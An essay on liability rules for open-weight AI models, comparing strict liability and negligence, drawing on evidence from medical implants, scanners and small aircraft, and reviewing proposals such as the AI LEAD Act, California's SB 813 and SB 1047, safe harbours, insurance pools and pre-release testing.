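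Suppose a company that never tests its model leaves so little evidence that half its victims can't prove what hurt them. Under strict liability, its expected damages are then 2 instead of 4. If it tests and repairs the model, its records let every victim prove the connection. It spends 1 on testing and repairs and expects to pay 1 in damages, for the same total of 2, so it gains nothing by testing. Under negligence, it would spend 1 and owe no damages, provided the court accepted the testing and repairs as reasonable care.

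Weil argues the opposite about research, because negligence requires only well-established precautions, whereas a strictly liable company benefits from discovering new ones. The two arguments concern different kinds of knowledge. Strict liability encourages a company to learn how to prevent accidents, but not to keep records that connect its model to the accidents it failed to prevent.

The problem may be less serious for open-weight models, because the patient's expert in Case A can test the weights without seeing any internal documents. But outsiders can normally test them only after the release, and the tests won't reveal what the company knew.

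### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The AI researcher John Wentworth would put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and he thinks this is usually the manufacturer. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that it wouldn't matter who was liable if bargaining cost nothing. If sparks from a train burn a farmer's crops, and the cheapest solution is to plant clover, which doesn't burn as easily, a liable railway would pay the farmer to plant it. Real bargaining is slow and expensive, so the law should try to put liability on the right party from the start.

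Wentworth argues that some users of any popular product will be careless or malicious, and that only the designer can make the product safe enough to allow for this. The maker of a valuable product can pay for the damage and raise its price, so he doesn't regard liability as a ban. Unlike Weil, he generally opposes punitive damages, because a company that has to pay for more than the harm it does may abandon a worthwhile product.

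One critic replied that Meta's Llama 2 was a component, like steel or plastic, and that making steel companies insure against its misuse would be a bad idea. Wentworth answered that businesses already deal with this problem. When one company orders a lot of steel from another, their lawyers agree on who will be responsible for what, and the price reflects the agreement.

That answer works for steel but not for a free model, because the releaser has no price to raise and doesn't negotiate with the people who download the weights. Wentworth also thinks that companies selling products with great potential for misuse should know their customers, which is impossible when anyone can download the product anonymously. The critic's comparison has the same weakness as the Teflon comparison, since the model in Case A may have been faulty from the start.

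Wentworth's rule is more useful if a court applies it to each precaution separately. Suppose 200 firms build medical apps on the model in Case A, and each would have to spend 0.02 to find the error about ibuprofen. Together they would spend 4, while the releaser could find and repair it once for 1. But only the app firm can compare a patient's question with her list of medicines. In Case B, the hospital and its software supplier can repair the security hole at any time, but the releaser's best opportunity to prevent the attack was before it published the weights.

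### Could only large companies afford to publish?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues that if developers were liable for what other people do with their tools, only large firms could publish them. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a similar worry from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers.

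The worked example seems to contradict Howard, because the company with assets of 20 publishes under strict liability and the richer one doesn't. But the smaller company is risking everything it owns, which many people would refuse to do. Winning a lawsuit can also be expensive. Suppose a volunteer gains 0.5 from publishing a model that benefits others by 10. Even if the model is untested and has an expected harm of 4, releasing it has a net benefit to society of 6.5. A volunteer who can't afford to spend 1 on testing and won't risk losing a house won't publish the model, so a liability shield could do some good in this case.

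Wentworth suggested that open-source projects could form limited liability companies to protect their members' personal assets. But a company with no assets has nothing to lose in a lawsuit, so liability wouldn't give it any reason to spend money on safety.

Lawmakers could instead require releasers to hold enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer could read a model's test results before release and charge a careful releaser 1 instead of 4 for full cover. The releaser would still pay 2 in total, including the testing, so it would not release the model if its private gain was 1.5.

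Howard's warning is therefore most convincing for strict liability with compulsory insurance. A negligence rule is easier on small releasers because the precautions it requires depend on how dangerous the model is.

### Keeping the weights private, or publishing from abroad

A company can also respond to liability by running the model as a closed service. Suppose the service would bring in 1.3 before safety spending and liability. Suppose also that the usual spending of 1 would reduce the remaining risk to 0.1%, because the company could keep repairing the model. Under strict liability, the company would gain 0.2 from the closed service and lose 0.5 from an open release, so it would keep the weights private. Under negligence, it would gain 0.3 from the closed service and 0.5 from an open release, so it would release the weights. The closed service is safer, but users lose the benefits of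 having the weights.

Strict liability can lead a company to spend less on safety if victims can rarely trace an open model back to it. If victims have a 30% chance of tracing the model, the company would gain 0.3 by publishing the weights untested, but only 0.2 by testing them first or by running a closed service whose logs would identify it, so it would choose the most dangerous of the three options. Under negligence, it would do best by testing the weights and publishing them. Ramakrishnan points out that only negligence gives a company tempted by an untraceable release reason to worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

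Liability has little effect on a releaser that no court can force to pay. For an American victim, an AI company in Beijing with no American assets is much like a company with no assets. If an American company withdrew a tested model because of liability and its users switched to an untested foreign one, the expected harm would rise from 1 to 4. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's tort judgments, but concedes it may not be feasible.

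He also gives an example of harm that tort law can't deal with even when the releaser is American. Chinese laboratories might learn from Llama 4 and catch up with OpenAI, which might then rush out a model that injures someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury, so he thinks governments may need to regulate open release directly.

American courts can still reach American firms that build products on foreign models. A firm that is liable for its product's mistakes has a reason to prefer a model with convincing test results, or one whose releaser agrees to share the cost of claims. This could encourage even a foreign releaser to test its models, but only if enough of those firms have assets to lose. The app firm in Case A may have too few, and the criminal in Case B has no reason to care how safe the model is.

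## What happened to safety and innovation when liability changed in other industries?

Economists have studied how companies and their customers responded to liability in manufacturing, medical devices and small aircraft. Moderate liability was generally associated with more research, and lawsuits seem to have pushed some companies towards safer products. But when patients sued the suppliers of a cheap raw material, many suppliers stopped selling to an entire industry. No study appears to have measured how liability affects open-weight releases, so the evidence comes from industries that are only partly comparable.

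### Liability costs and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their R&D intensity, meaning research spending relative to the size of the business. At the average level, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%, but at very high levels they reduced innovation. The connection was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to avoid design-defect claims.

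The data compare large firms between 1980 and 1984 and don't show what happened after a change in the law. A firm with unusual products may spend more on research and pay more for liability insurance without one causing the other. Research spending also isn't the same as safety spending.

In Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo describe their later study of American states that limited doctors' malpractice liability. Medical device patenting fell in those states compared with states that made no such change. The effect was strongest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim. The likely reason is that doctors who worried less about lawsuits had less need for devices that help prevent mistakes.

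AI could work similarly. If app firms and clinics are liable for bad medical advice, they have a reason to choose a model that handles drug interactions well, even if nobody can sue the releaser. But a device maker earns money when doctors want safer devices, whereas the releaser of a free model gains from demand for safer models only if it also sells something.

### Why DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

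The closest parallel to Case A is the litigation over Vitek's jaw implants, which contained DuPont's Teflon. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, most of them after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the sales. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

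DuPont responded by refusing to supply manufacturers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced claims over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the implant maker to promise to cover any claims and to prove beforehand that it had the insurance or assets to do so. Small firms would have found those terms hardest to meet.

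Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new inventions using 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They searched the patents' text to find categories made up mostly of implants, and compared these with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, where inventors might have given up because the products themselves had failed.

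After 1990, each implant category produced about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicted, a fall of 36%. The gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. The decline affected small and large firms and both valuable and minor patents, although it was smaller for the six largest patent holders. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new high-risk implants also fell. Patenting of the raw materials did not fall, even at DuPont. Implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that they could stop supplying implant makers and carry on as before.

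The loss of suppliers is a convincing explanation for the fall in implant patents, though perhaps not the only one. Patients might have become afraid of implants, but Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in the number of implant operations. If implant makers had mainly feared lawsuits against themselves, foreign firms selling in the same market would probably have cut back too. Yet American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the United States.

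The study's main weakness is that it counts inventions rather than measuring their effects on patients. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. But that figure doesn't fully account for injuries the devices might have caused, and some of the devices might have been as bad as Vitek's.

### What Congress did for the suppliers

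In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a company that supplies raw materials or components for implants ask a court for early dismissal of claims against it. The company qualifies only if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, and if what it supplied wasn't dangerous or defective. By 2016, suppliers had relied on the Act in five cases and succeeded in all of them.

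The component-parts doctrine already gave suppliers much of this protection, and DuPont had won its trials without the Act. The Act mainly helped by letting suppliers get out of a lawsuit before spending millions of dollars on it. This matters for AI releasers too, since a rule under which they usually win may not reassure them if winning takes ten years.

Implant patenting returned to its earlier position relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery. The difference before and after the Act was statistically weak, and implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better protection by contract. Patenting did not later surge to make up for the shortfall, so the inventions seem to have been lost rather than delayed.

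### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

The results were milder when patients sued the companies that made the finished devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed, but by less. The decline didn't spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting didn't slow.

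The devices the companies introduced during and after the litigation were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries, and the companies filed more safety-related patents. So the lawsuits appear to have delayed new products but made them safer.

Part of the reason for the delay may be that lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit, since a plaintiff can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. If the releaser in Case A published a corrected model after the patient sued, her lawyers might likewise use the correction against it, but other patients would need that correction quickly.

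Companies that attract lawsuits may differ from others in ways the data don't show. When Galasso and Luo compared only closely related products within the same company, the estimated decline was about half as large. They also checked their results using a database hidden from the public, where for twenty years the FDA let manufacturers report problems with about 100 kinds of device. Reported problems made lawsuits more likely only when they appeared in the public database. Faults in open-weight models are more like those publicly reported problems, because anyone can test the models, whereas a closed model's developer can keep more of its test results private.

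### Safer scanners without more liability

Companies also improve safety when customers become worried. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and other medical radiation accidents over the next two years.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents on controlling radiation with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine from 2005 to 2015. After the accidents, each radiation-safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than expected, or roughly 110% more. Applications to sell new radiation scanners rose by about 30% compared with other devices. Some improvements were simple, such as warnings when the dose was too high. Manufacturers also revived an old method of constructing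 images that needed far more computing but, according to Brookings, could cut the dose by up to 80–90% for some scans.

The manufacturers' legal liability hadn't increased in this case, though it is sometimes discussed as evidence about liability. The hospitals had set the machines wrongly, and courts cleared the manufacturers. But doctors and patients now knew more about the danger, and hospitals became more willing to replace their scanners. The result also rests on only eight categories of safety patents. With other comparison groups, the increase was smaller, between 36% and 87%.

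Defenders of open models could cite the scanner case as evidence that publicity can improve safety without lawsuits. Publicity works best when buyers can understand the danger and choose a safer product. The app firm in Case A could do this if someone published a test of drug interactions. The patient probably couldn't, since she may not know which model the app uses.

### Small aircraft and the people who fly them

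Congress reduced liability for makers of small aircraft with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended most claims against them over planes more than 18 years old. Some owners were flying planes built in the 1930s and 1940s, and manufacturers had been facing lawsuits over almost everything they had ever sold.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. The manufacturers had designed these planes years earlier, so any immediate change in safety had to come mainly from owners and pilots. The study followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law.

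Once the owner could no longer sue the manufacturer, the annual probability of an accident fell by about 11%. Owners retired some older planes, and pilots flew much less at night. Among planes that crashed because of weather, more had undergone a recent inspection and more of the crews were wearing seatbelts. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the same test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such drop, which makes it less likely that planes become safer at 18 years old regardless of the law.

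The details are less certain than the headline figure. The researchers estimated that the law could have prevented about 58 deaths a year, but they found a decline only in minor accidents. They estimated that decline at nearly 100%, which they thought was too large. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that in the published version, the overall reduction was 13.6% and major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure also fell.

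Even if the figures are right, they don't show that planes are safer when manufacturers have no liability. The study left out the manufacturers' precautions, because the law couldn't change the design of a plane built in 1970. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of information about safety, so other consumers might not respond the same way.

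*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) gives another reason to think that liability made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and the paper concludes that this reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. The fleet grew older as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt planes, which crash more often. A recession and expensive fuel hurt sales in the early 1980s too, so liability may not explain the entire drop.

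Cessna and Beech resumed making small planes after the 1994 law. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law even though it took away their members' right to sue, apparently because they cared more about being able to buy new planes. People who didn't fly but could be hurt in a crash had no similar reason to give up their claims.

### Software and insurance

There is less evidence about software because courts have allowed so few injury claims. The nearest comparison is with laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. But the laws mainly require disclosure, not compensation, and warned customers could protect themselves by watching their accounts, so the reduction is weak evidence that companies improved their security.

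The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may eventually provide better evidence, but most of its duties don't apply yet, so it's too early to tell whether open-source maintainers will improve their code or withdraw it. In a 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, most respondents knew little or nothing about the Act. Any evidence from the Act will also concern security rules more than damages for injured people.

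*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. That is plausible for a company that already keeps good records, but the paper argues by analogy and doesn't compare outcomes with and without the rules.

Insurers' behaviour shows that they are uncertain about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. Specialist insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate policies for AI failures. No study appears to have tested whether such insurance makes developers more careful.

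The exclusions could still affect who gets sued. If the app firm in Case A buys an ordinary policy with this wording, it may find out after the patient is injured that it isn't covered. The patient's lawyers would then have the same reason to pursue the releaser that Vitek's patients had to pursue DuPont.

### Which lessons apply to free, copyable models?

The implant industry has a lot in common with open-weight AI. In both, a large company supplies a general-purpose component, and many small firms build risky products with it. The supplier knows little about those products, and a small firm may go bankrupt after an accident. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw for these reasons.

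However, DuPont could stop selling to implant makers while continuing to supply everyone else, whereas a releaser that publishes under Apache 2.0 can't exclude medical firms. It could choose a licence that forbids medical advice, but it would have trouble enforcing this against people it doesn't know. If it feared lawsuits over medical harm enough, it might stop publishing for everyone, including programmers and researchers whose work has nothing to do with medicine. Withdrawal could therefore do more damage than it did with implants.

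A model supplier's withdrawal would also do less harm in one respect, because an app firm could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, while implant makers had to stockpile polymer or look for other suppliers and materials. But like the pilots with ageing planes, the firm would then be relying on an old product because the supplier had stopped making better ones.

Releasers also vary more in what they stand to gain. Sales to implant makers were a negligible part of DuPont's business. A company that publishes a model to attract customers or weaken a rival has much more to gain, so it would be less likely to stop. A university or volunteer might gain so little that even a small risk of a lawsuit would stop them from releasing a model.

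The implant evidence mainly supports protecting suppliers of sound components from claims over other people's products. It gives little support for protecting a releaser whose model was already faulty, as the one in Case A may have been. Even the 1998 Act doesn't protect a supplier whose own material was defective.

The scanner evidence applies best to companies that also sell access to their models, because they can earn money from a reputation for safety, and less well to releases that earn nothing. Another difference is that hospitals could get rid of a dangerous scanner, whereas the criminal in Case B would have good reason to keep an old model.

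Like releasers, aircraft manufacturers could face claims for as long as anyone used their product. The app firm resembles an aircraft owner because it can test the model, add checks and decide not to use it for dangerous tasks. Limiting the releaser's liability might therefore make the firm more careful. The patients in Case B can't take these precautions.

But the 1994 law ended claims only after a plane had been flying for 18 years, by which time many of its faults would have been found. Manufacturers could still be sued before then, so they had to consider lawsuits when they designed new planes. A disclaimer that protected a releaser from the first day would remove that concern before anyone outside the company had used the model.

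## What could replace a blanket shield?

Legislators could attach conditions to a shield for releasers, as in the 1994 aircraft law, or put the liability on someone else. The options include Choi's fault threshold for donated code, Weil's strict liability, the EU's exemption for non-commercial software, suing the deployer first, and testing models before release. Several would leave the patients in Case A or Case B with nobody to sue.

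### Making the deployer pay first

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) allocates liability according to where a fault in an AI system's data comes from and how often the system changes. Its simplest example is software that reads number plates at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. If users manipulate a chatbot that keeps learning from them, the developer and deployer would share liability.

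Under one proposal, liability for open-source AI would fall "first and foremost" on the deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose. The app firm in Case A knows that patients will rely on its answers, and it can include the cost of testing and insurance in the subscription price. A developer who releases a model for free would face little risk of liability.

The main difficulty is that the deployer may be unable to correct the fault or pay for the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that the last company to deal with the user may lack the knowledge or technical means to correct the fault. Open weights reduce this problem because the deployer can fine-tune the model, but a five-person firm may still lack the money to compensate a patient.

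Their general scheme also leads to the opposite result in Case A. If the model was wrong about ibuprofen because its training data contained too little about drug interactions, the scheme would normally make the developer liable. In Case B the deployer is the criminal, so under this rule the patients would have no one they could realistically sue.

### The same rules for open and closed models

Supporters of equal treatment want the law to ignore whether a developer publishes its weights. The law could hold all developers to a standard of reasonable care, which can allow open release. It could also require them all to take the same precautions, such as monitoring users and shutting down a dangerous model, but neither is possible once the weights are public.

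*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that even holding open and closed models to the same standard would amount to strict liability for open models, because a developer can always protect a closed model better. That overstates the problem, since a jury in a negligence case can weigh what users would lose if the company kept the weights private. The argument is more convincing where a claimant has to identify a safer alternative design, because a closed version of the same model is an obvious candidate.

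The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, comes close to equal treatment. Its liability rules make no exception for free or open-source AI and apply to any "sale or distribution". The patient in Case A therefore wouldn't have to investigate why the company gave its model away.

The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. The developer would also be strictly liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. For careless design, the claimant would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design. The bill doesn't repeat this requirement for strict liability, so lawyers would probably argue about whether it applies.

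**Disclaimers.** Section 201 bars developers from including terms that waive any right or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the bill covers, and makes such terms unenforceable. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary confirms that this applies to contracts between developers and deployers as well as consumer terms. A releaser could probably still decline to promise anything about its model, because the bill creates no implied warranty. But Apache 2.0's exclusion of damages would be unenforceable even against the app firm.

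The bill also allows lawsuits over a breach of section 201 itself, and the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. A student might therefore break the law just by releasing a small model under the standard MIT licence. The sponsors could avoid this by making the clause unenforceable without prohibiting it.

The original developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" of the system, and a deployer who makes one takes on a developer's liability. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it alters something such as the system's purpose, function or design.

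These rules rarely help the releaser of an open model. Apache 2.0 authorises every modification, so neither the app firm's fine-tuning nor the criminal's removal of the safeguards would be unauthorised. A licence that forbade removing safeguards might not help either, since releasers know that people remove them anyway. The EU directive's wording about authorised modifications causes a similar problem. The app firm would probably still be liable, because the bill treats anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, and the app is an AI system.

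If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. If the developer in Case A were in Beijing, for example, the patient could sue the app firm for the developer's mistakes as well as the firm's own. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but a company with no American assets could still ignore a judgment.

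The bill would help the patients in Case B because it covers foreseeable misuse, though they would still have to prove a defect and causation. It is less clear whether the hospital could sue. The bill counts financial loss as harm and its headings refer to harm to businesses, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

An article in the National Law Review lists the bill's retroactivity as a shortcoming, since it would apply to any lawsuit begun after its enactment. This would be hardest on people who release open models, because they can't change or withdraw old ones. Applying the bill only to models released after it took effect would address this objection. The bill also gives claimants four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, with no final cut-off like the EU's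 ten years.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as "introduced." The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would let states keep or pass stronger protections. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or blame someone else. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would go further and make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI. Neither Case A nor Case B fits the Rhode Island bill easily, because the patient in Case A was a user and a human directed the attack in Case B.

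### Different rules for different components

Nobel and colleagues think the present law encourages the wrong kind of openness. A company that publishes dangerous weights can argue that it gave up control and so didn't cause the harm that followed, while publishing its safety tests and operating records gives claimants evidence to use against it. Publishing weights may therefore carry the least legal risk, even though it is the hardest release to undo.

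They want the law to penalise reckless distribution of high-risk components and to protect the transparency that outsiders need to check a model. They also suggest a "duty to inquire" for commercial users that would grow with the risk of the product. The app firm in Case A would have to read the model card and look for known faults before selling medical advice, while a company using the model to sort holiday photographs could do much less.

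This approach would give the releaser in Case A a reason to disclose the model's weakness on drug interactions. But the protection would have to be narrow. If publishing a bad test result protected the company from claims about the fault itself, the company could disclose the danger and release the model anyway. A legislature could instead bar claimants from using the published test as evidence but let them test the weights themselves.

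Nobel and colleagues present these ideas as a research agenda and acknowledge the risks of driving out volunteers and infringing free speech. It's also unclear who would decide which components are high-risk. The weights in Case B are a plausible candidate if tests show they can support serious attacks, but in Case A the risk from the same weights may not be apparent until someone asks about warfarin.

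### Protection in return for an audit

Ball proposes a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they met stated conditions. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers at least once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards couldn't be sued in tort for other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

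Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company because the fraudster used a telephone, and Ball thinks developers can't reasonably pay for all the harm people do with a general-purpose technology. But phone and power companies can disconnect a customer, and Ball notes that many such industries are heavily regulated. The releaser of an open model can't disconnect anyone, so an audit before release would have to make up for that.

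A certified releaser would probably owe nothing in Case B. It might lose the protection if its own tests had shown that the model could break into hospitals and it published the weights anyway. In Case A the safe harbour would probably not apply, because asking whether two medicines are safe together isn't misuse. The releaser could argue that the app firm misused a general-purpose model by selling medical advice with it.

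Developers might choose the most lenient auditor. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke an auditor's licence after serious misconduct, which would end protection for every developer that auditor had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid careless auditors, but it would also punish companies that did nothing wrong. Developers of closed models could tighten their safeguards while they looked for another auditor, but a developer that had released open weights would remain exposed to claims over copies it couldn't change.

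Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes nearly the opposite approach by protecting developers of very expensive models from claims over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Companies already have too little incentive to prevent harm larger than they could pay for, so protecting them from those claims seems hard to justify.

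#### How California dropped its safe harbour

California considered a version of Ball's idea in SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the original bill gave developers a complete defence to claims for injury and property damage if a private body had certified the model. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so even a grossly negligent developer could have used the defence.

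The committee's analysis objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. It also found weak safeguards against bias. The certifiers would have audited their own independence, and Fathom hoped to become one of them. Business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

The defence also required the model to be certified when the injury happened. If a certifier withdrew its approval two years after an open release, the releaser would have lost its protection while thousands of copies remained in use. This risk would have given releasers a strong incentive to test carefully before release, but it might also have made the protection too uncertain to be worth much.

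Legislators weakened the defence in stages. By May 2025, certification created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The governor signed the final version on September 9, 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no safe harbour. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors, and developers do not have to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit, an audit that met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome.

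This is a sensible compromise for Case A. The releaser could show the jury that it had passed an audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never asked about drug interactions. In Case B, the audit would help the releaser more if the auditor had tested the model with its safeguards removed. The law treats free releases like any others, although a volunteer is less likely to be able to afford an audit.

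### Protection in return for disclosure or good governance

The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would require less of developers. It would make a developer immune from liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The bill would require the developer to publish a model card and a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and keep both up to date. A developer that releases its model for free could do this at little cost.

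*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the senator's office, argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. A doctor can compare an answer with the patient's notes and usually has insurance. But some errors are hard for even a good doctor to notice, and publishing a model card doesn't make a model safer. Lummis's proposed immunity would be easier to defend if it covered only the faults that the model card disclosed.

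The RISE Act wouldn't protect anyone in Case A, because the patient consulted the app without a professional. If a pharmacist had used the app to advise her, she would have to claim against the pharmacist. The bill doesn't apply to Case B. It was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*, drafted by scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes protection specifically for free open-source AI. It is an academic proposal, not a government bill. People who give away code modules for AI would not be liable if they clearly explained what the modules do and what risks they carry. Someone who gives away a whole AI system could have their liability reduced or removed by showing that they had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken corresponding safety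 measures.

The draft therefore sets a higher standard for the releaser of a complete model than for the author of a small library, which makes sense. But it bases the protection on the release being free, and a large company can give away a model for commercial reasons. The protection also depends on the releaser's general procedures, and the company in Case A might have an excellent compliance department and still have missed the error about ibuprofen. A court could address this by reducing liability only where the procedures covered the danger that caused the harm. In Case B, the releaser would then have to show that it had prepared for people removing the safeguards.

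### Extra duties for the most powerful models

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's Attorney General could have sued over violations, and the bill would have voided contract terms waiving liability for them.

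Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for taking care over altered copies unless someone spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune the model. That person then became the developer of a new model. Both the app firm and the criminal would have spent far less, so the releaser couldn't have avoided its duties by pointing to their changes.

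Nobel and colleagues count SB 1047 among the proposals that would in practice have prevented some open releases, because developers cannot monitor or repair copies that other people hold. The final text partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown mechanism only for copies the developer controlled. But the duty of care also covered other copies, and a cautious company might have met it by keeping its weights private.

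Newsom objected that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous as an expensive one. Cost is a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, far below California's threshold. Ball adds that any fixed threshold will soon cover ordinary models, because today's most advanced systems will become routine. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead, which would cover a rich company's smaller models but may miss a capable newcomer.

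A test of what the model can do would be a better threshold, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the duties apply. A legislature could use computing power to decide who must run the test, and the results to decide what other duties they have.

Thresholds have the major advantage of leaving students and hobbyists alone, though they would do little for the patient in Case A, whose injury was serious but far from catastrophic. In Case B, a single hospital attack might also cause well under $500 million in damage. Ordinary negligence law would have to deal with both cases.

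### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Lawmakers could require anyone who releases a capable model to carry insurance. This would help people harmed by the model collect damages, but only if they first proved that the releaser was liable. Insurers might also refuse to cover copies that nobody can trace or withdraw, so the requirement could end open release by small organisations. Exempting models below a capability threshold would limit that effect.

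American nuclear law offers a way to insure against losses too large for one company to cover. Each operator of a large reactor buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared pool after a very expensive accident. AI companies could form a similar pool, but nuclear plants are few and licensed, whereas anyone can download an openly released model. People and companies that release models from abroad would also be hard to include.

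A compensation fund could pay victims without making them prove who was at fault. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of the money in the federal vaccine injury programme, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases, where lawyers and administration take much of the rest. A tax on each dose funds the vaccine programme. A free download has no price to tax, so an AI fund would need another source of money, such as cloud companies and businesses that sell products built on models.

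Motor insurance may be the closest precedent for Case B. In Britain, insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. An AI fund could similarly pay the two patients even if the police never found the criminal or worked out which model he had used, which no other design does.

Critics would say a fund lets careless companies pass the cost of their mistakes on to careful ones. The fund could reduce this problem by suing a negligent releaser to recover what it paid. It would also have to decide whether AI caused the injury, which is harder than deciding whether a car did. The patient in Case A could show her conversation with the app, but a ransomware victim may never learn whether the attacker used a model.

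### Testing before release

A regulator can act before a disaster whose damages the developer could not pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that advanced models should have to pass outside tests, as aircraft do. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards.

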